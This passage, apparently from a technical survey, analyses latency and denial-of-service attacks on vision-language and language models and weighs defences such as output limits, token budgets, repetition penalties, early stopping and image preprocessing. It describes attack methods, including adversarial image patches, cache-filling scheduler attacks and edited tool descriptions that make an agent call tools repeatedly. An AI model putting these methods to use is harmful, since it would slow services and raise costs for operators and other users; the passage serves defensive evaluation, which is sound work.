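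The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack changes nothing else. Gu and colleagues describe several ways these assumptions fail. A timeout or a full buffer may turn the delay into lost data. In a test of AESOP, an attack on chains of several models, an operator using the defences had to choose between letting throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second and discarding 96.7% of the data. Delays can also build up from one request to the next. The harm depends on what the system does with a late result. In driving simulations, an attack on object tracking called SlowTrack led to crashes in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks, but a car that pulls over when its perception is late would have stopped instead.

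### The output limit as a ceiling on the factor

For an attack on answer length, A cannot exceed the output limit divided by the normal answer length. ChronoPatch, which searches for a small patch using only the finished answers, reached this ceiling on InternVL3-8B. Its attacked answers to MS-COCO images averaged 1,022 of the 1,024 permitted tokens, while clean answers averaged about 244, giving the maximum A of 4.2. With a limit of 512 tokens, A for the same images could have been at most 2.1.

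Xing and colleagues also tested photographs from Flickr30K, another captioning dataset, and those results show how much of the available room the attack used on each model:

| Model (output limit) | Clean tokens | Attacked tokens | Factor reached | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large (512) | 23 | 32 | 1.4 | 22.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (1,024) | 126 | 183 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (1,024) | 407 | 921 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
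| InternVL3-8B (1,024) | 243 | 1,015 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The attack pushed both InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL close to the limit on answer length. InternVL3 looks nearly twice as vulnerable mostly because Qwen3-VL's normal answers are longer. Answers from BLIP and LLaVA stayed well below their limits, so something other than the limit kept them short.

An operator can use the two formulas together to choose a limit. With f = 0.6 and a deadline of twice the normal time, any limit below 2.67 × 244, or about 650 tokens, keeps a typical InternVL3 request on time however good the attack is. In Xing and colleagues' measurements, decoding made up more of the time, partly because they left out image preprocessing. Response time rose by 293% when length rose by 320%, which implies that f was about 0.92 and that the limit would have to be about 510 tokens. Both limits are for an average picture, and an accurate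 description of a crowded scene may well be longer.

### Do long answers slow down other users?

Most measurements so far concern the attacked request itself. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, study the effect on other users of the same server. They argue that attacks on answer length are largely ineffective against modern serving software, and that an attacker does more damage by putting pressure on the scheduler and the shared key-value (KV) cache. All their tests used text-only prompts.

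Their argument rests on continuous batching, in which the scheduler decides after every token which requests to run. When a short answer ends, a waiting request takes its place at once, so a long answer occupies only one of the available places. Older servers wait for the longest answer in a batch to finish before starting the next batch, so one very long answer holds up all the others.

Wang and colleagues estimate that, if the server has enough memory and is not close to full, one malicious request adds at most its own prefill time divided by the number of places to another user's expected wait. For a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, that is about 6 milliseconds, whether the malicious answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. In a first test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, half to three quarters of requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that uses text prompts to cause repetition. Normal users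 waited only about 3% to 6% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because all running requests share memory bandwidth.

Long answers can block other requests by filling the server's memory cache. Every unfinished answer takes up more of the cache with each token, and when the cache is full, the server stops admitting new requests. By default it handles them in order of arrival, so a request that doesn't fit also blocks smaller ones behind it that would. The server may also have to evict a running request and recompute its cache later. The Fill and Squeeze attack fills the cache with long answers and then keeps it near the point where evictions occur. The attacker is an ordinary customer who estimates the memory load from the outside.

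The next table gives the average time, in seconds, that normal users waited for their first token. It covers two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and three existing length attacks. The ranges run from the weakest to the strongest variant tested.

| Model | vLLM, no attack | vLLM, length attacks | vLLM, Fill and Squeeze | SGLang, length attacks | SGLang, Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
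| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12–1.80 | 11.05–35.95 | 0.09–12.65 | 42.40 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13–10.55 | 97.83–104.50 | 174.79–267.30 | 212.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10–13.29 | 5.31–16.08 | 0.10–57.53 | 55.07 |

On vLLM, Fill and Squeeze was far more damaging than length attacks for two of the three models. But the claim that length attacks barely affect other users is too strong. On the DeepSeek model, a length attack that did not use information about the server's state made normal users wait more than 13 seconds, longer than under one of the two versions of Fill and Squeeze. On SGLang, length attacks did more damage than Fill and Squeeze on two models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang reserving memory for up to 4,096 future tokens as soon as it admits a request.

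They add that the older attacks generally need more traffic or more money to achieve the same effect. On SGLang, Fill and Squeeze has only a small advantage. With Gemma3, the strongest length attack used 262 requests and cost $0.99, while Fill and Squeeze used 340 requests and cost $0.86. With the DeepSeek model, the length attack cost $3.08 and Fill and Squeeze cost $2.96.

Judging by the eviction counts on vLLM, length attacks seem to harm other users only once memory runs out. Of the three attacks, Engorgio caused no evictions on any model and hardly changed the time to the first token. The other two caused between 89 and 3,414 evictions and delayed normal users every time. Fill and Squeeze also depends on long answers to fill the cache, so it is more a better-timed way of using length attacks than an alternative to them. An image that prolongs a VLM's answer could presumably fill the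 cache too, but the paper does not test this.

These results also depend on the server's size and settings. The main tests used one graphics processor and the default scheduler. When the researchers spread the model over four processors, the extra memory greatly reduced the delay, and with eight the attack no longer worked. They did not attack any production service.

### Where length alone is enough

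Wang and colleagues call length attacks "self-inflicted" because the attacker waits for the long answer. This is true when the attacker types a malicious prompt, but an attacker can also post an altered image online or place it in front of a camera for somebody else's model to process, making the person or machine using that model wait instead.

A VLM running on a robot or in a car has no other users to protect and handles one request at a time, so continuous batching brings no benefit and the deadline formula applies directly. In tests, readable text in front of a camera has slowed such models by a factor of up to seven. On battery power, every extra token also uses energy the device needs for other functions.

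The extra tokens also cost the cloud operator money. If 5% of requests carry images that make the answer 4.2 times as long, and all requests normally have answers of similar length, the total number of output tokens rises by 16%. A server with spare capacity can handle this at a higher cost, but near full capacity requests can start to queue. In a simple model where all requests share a server equally, a request takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as on an idle server, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. At 80% that is 5 times as long. With 16% more work, ρ rises to 93% and the request takes about 14 times as long. Real servers slow down less than in this model, because decoding several requests together takes little more time than decoding one until the batch gets large.

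Gu and colleagues measured this effect in a different kind of system. An attack called GateDrain makes a device send more of its images to a shared cloud model. It raised demand on the cloud by a factor of only 2.16, but when the cloud was close to full capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for other users' requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the traffic arrived.

### Output limits and token budgets

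An output limit is the only defence in this group that guarantees a maximum output length. Gu and colleagues point out that many limits in other systems apply too late to save computation. An object detector that reports at most ten objects may still have processed thousands of candidates. In a language model, every output token requires one decoding step, so stopping the output also stops the computation. The limit has no effect on prefill, which finishes before decoding begins.

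The limit works however the attacker causes the long answer, including through a backdoor or altered weights. It also doesn't rely on detecting malicious images, so an attacker can't bypass it by evading detection. According to the survey, an attack on reasoning models called ReasoningBomb evaded three kinds of detector in 98.4% to 99.8% of cases.

Asking the model to be brief is a weaker defense. One prompt that asks for concise reasoning shortened responses by about 48%, and a method that adjusts the model's weights shortened reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. Both help with ordinary requests, but neither stops a model that an attacker has pushed into a long answer.

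A limit on answer length also harms honest users who need long answers. On MS-COCO, Qwen3-VL's clean answers averaged 403 tokens, so a limit of 512 would hold any attack to about 1.3 times that average but would probably also cut off many normal descriptions. Gu and colleagues note that limits on reasoning do the most harm on the hardest questions, which need the longest answers. They prefer limits that adapt to a request's difficulty, although an attacker may be able to make an easy request look hard.

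A limit on answer length does little damage if the model names the main object before it rambles. The reflection backdoor in driving models, however, puts an irrelevant passage before the driving advice. That passage seems to take roughly 250 tokens, so a limit of 200 would stop the delay but also remove the advice.

According to the survey, limits on output length do little harm when the task has a natural maximum, as grounding does. A box or a click takes a few dozen tokens at most if the model doesn't reason first, so an operator who uses a VLM only to locate buttons could set a very low limit and lose nothing. The operator could not do this for a service that also describes pictures, unless the software sets a separate limit for each type of request.

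Because a limit on one answer does not restrict how many a customer requests, operators can add a token budget per user, which counts a 1,000-token answer a hundred times as heavily as a 10-token one. Wang and colleagues warn that per-account limits only slow an attacker who can open many accounts. A cap on the memory each customer can occupy works better, provided the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. Letting small requests overtake large ones that don't fit in the available memory would remove most of the blocking, but if the scheduler favours small requests too strongly, users with long documents may never be served.

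The defence against GateDrain shows that a budget can cause a system to reject many honest requests. Separate budgets for each source protected logged-in customers but did not stop a flood from many invented identities. Adding one budget for all unidentified traffic cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system then rejected 52.1% of honest unidentified requests, up from 2.8%.

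A token budget can even help the attacker when the image comes from a third party, because the software counts the long answer against the budget of the person who asked about the image. If every image on a website makes the answer four times as long, that person's budget runs out four times as fast.

### Penalising repetition

Many prolonged answers are repetitive, and operators can discourage repetition without lowering the limit. The mildest measure is a repetition penalty, which usually divides the score of every token that has already appeared by a constant r if the score is positive and multiplies it by r if the score is negative. With r = 1.2, a score of 6 becomes 5, which lowers that token's odds against a token that hasn't appeared by a factor of about 2.7. Because the penalty applies at every step, a loop is harder to sustain.

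Xing and colleagues tested r = 1.2 on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images for each of two models:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in attacked length | 45.40% | 66.27% |
| Clean answers that changed | 94 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Change in average clean length | −3.91% | +7.00% |

If these pairs resembled the main test, attacked answers still averaged about 510 tokens on Qwen3-VL and 345 on InternVL3, or 27% and 41% more than the clean answers. On InternVL3, that would be a large improvement, from 4.2 times the clean length to about 1.4 times.

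The number of changed answers doesn't measure harm. The penalty applies to "the" as much as to a word in a loop, so it will often change the wording of a normal description. The paper does not report whether the new answers were worse, and for captions the damage may be slight.

The penalty could cause serious errors in coordinates. Suppose a model that writes one token per digit is giving the box for the checkout button, (920, 700, 980, 760). By the third number, the digit 9 has already appeared. If 9 has a score of 8 at that point and the digit 8, which has not appeared, has a score of 7, the penalty lowers the score for 9 to 6.67, and the model writes 880 instead of 980. The horizontal centre of the box moves from 950 to 900, which is outside the button. Xing and colleagues' defence tests did not include boxes or clicks, so it is unclear how often this would happen. A service that offers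 both descriptions and grounding would do well to switch off the penalty while the model writes coordinates.

### Stopping an answer that repeats itself

Xing and colleagues also had the software stop an answer when more than 30% of the four-token runs in its last 128 tokens were repeats. This shortened attacked answers by 26.77% on Qwen3-VL and 36.02% on InternVL3, clearly less than the penalty did. The rule stopped only 29 of the 100 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3.

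The InternVL3 figures are hard to reconcile. In the main test, that model's attacked answers almost always reached the length limit. If 26 of 100 equally long answers disappeared, the average length would fall by only 26%. Either the results for the 100 images differed greatly from the rest, or one of the two numbers is wrong.

The rule caught surprisingly few attacked answers, given that on average about 66% of the four-token runs in InternVL3's attacked answers were repeats. Its 128-token window may be too short. If the model repeats a 150-token paragraph, the window never contains the same sentence twice. A longer window would catch such loops, but later, and it would also stop more legitimate lists and tables. The published results cover only the attacked answers that the rule ended, so they don't show how many clean answers it would have cut off.

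Early stopping did almost nothing against the joint attack on image and request by Ni and colleagues. They used a rule based on the share of distinct words,

NR = N_u / N_w, RR = 1 − NR,

where N_w is the number of words so far and N_u is the number of distinct ones. The thresholds were 0.55 for RR and 0.20 for NR, plus a limit of three consecutive repeats of the same phrase. Averaged over five models and two datasets, the rule shortened answers by 2.55%, response time by 2.63% and estimated energy use by 5.81%.

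The two word thresholds measure the same thing, because RR is 1 − NR. If either is enough to stop the answer, only the RR threshold of 0.55 matters, and a 400-word answer ends once it has fewer than 180 distinct words. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks, but it could also cut off ordinary long answers, because common words recur and the share of distinct words falls as any text gets longer. The more basic problem is that the joint attack produces long answers that rarely loop. Ni and colleagues also tried removing repeated phrases and odd symbols from the written request, but this does not help when the attacker changes only the image.

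### Processing the image first

Compression and blurring removed most of the effect of altered screenshots on clicks. They do less against ChronoPatch. Xing and colleagues applied four common transformations to attacked images before Qwen3-VL received them:

| Transformation | Increase in length | Increase in response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111% | 142% |
| Fewer colour levels | 45% | 50% |
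| Gaussian blur | 56% | 61% |
| JPEG compression | 59% | 67% |
| Random resizing and padding | 68% | 75% |

The exact benefit of reducing the number of colour levels is uncertain because the top row probably mixes two patch sizes. The reduction removed 59% of the extra tokens if answers were initially 111% longer than normal, or 66% if they were 133% longer, the main result for the larger patch. In either case, the answers remained almost one and a half times as long as normal.

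One likely reason for the difference is that MissClick alters each pixel by a small, precisely computed amount, much of which compression rounds away. ChronoPatch starts from a patch of any colour, and a coarse pattern survives rounding better. The experiments also measure different things. MissClick succeeds only if the click misses one particular element, while a weakened patch can still make an answer somewhat longer.

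### Defences against an attacker who knows them

Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested any of the defences they review against an adaptive latency attacker, but the survey reports one such test elsewhere. In the GateDrain experiments, an attacker who included the image processing in the optimisation defeated all twelve methods tried, among them JPEG compression, added noise, median filtering and random resizing. The device again sent at least 99.8% of the attacked images to the cloud, compared with 46.3% of ordinary ones. This system classifies images and does not write text, so the result suggests that similar defences for VLMs could fail but does not measure how well they work.

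Xing and colleagues computed their attack images without a defence and left them unchanged when testing defences, so their tests do not fill this gap. An adaptive test would be unusually simple for ChronoPatch, because its search uses only the length of the finished answer and needs no gradient through the defence. If the search ran on a server with a repetition penalty, it would favour patches that work despite the penalty. If the server used early stopping, the search would tend to keep images that cause long answers without obvious loops. Ni and colleagues show that such answers exist, at least when the attacker can also change the request. There seems to be no adaptive test of this kind on VLM answer length, though the many papers of recent months may include one.

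An attacker who adapts to a hard output limit still cannot make a single answer exceed it, but can cause many calls that each stay within it. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that edits the descriptions of an agent's software tools so that the agent keeps calling them. The attack produced chains of more than 60,000 tokens and raised the cost of a request by a factor of up to 658, while the agent still completed its task. A GUI agent that takes a new screenshot after every click also makes many calls. To protect it, the operator would need a budget for the whole task, set high enough to allow legitimate tasks that take many steps.
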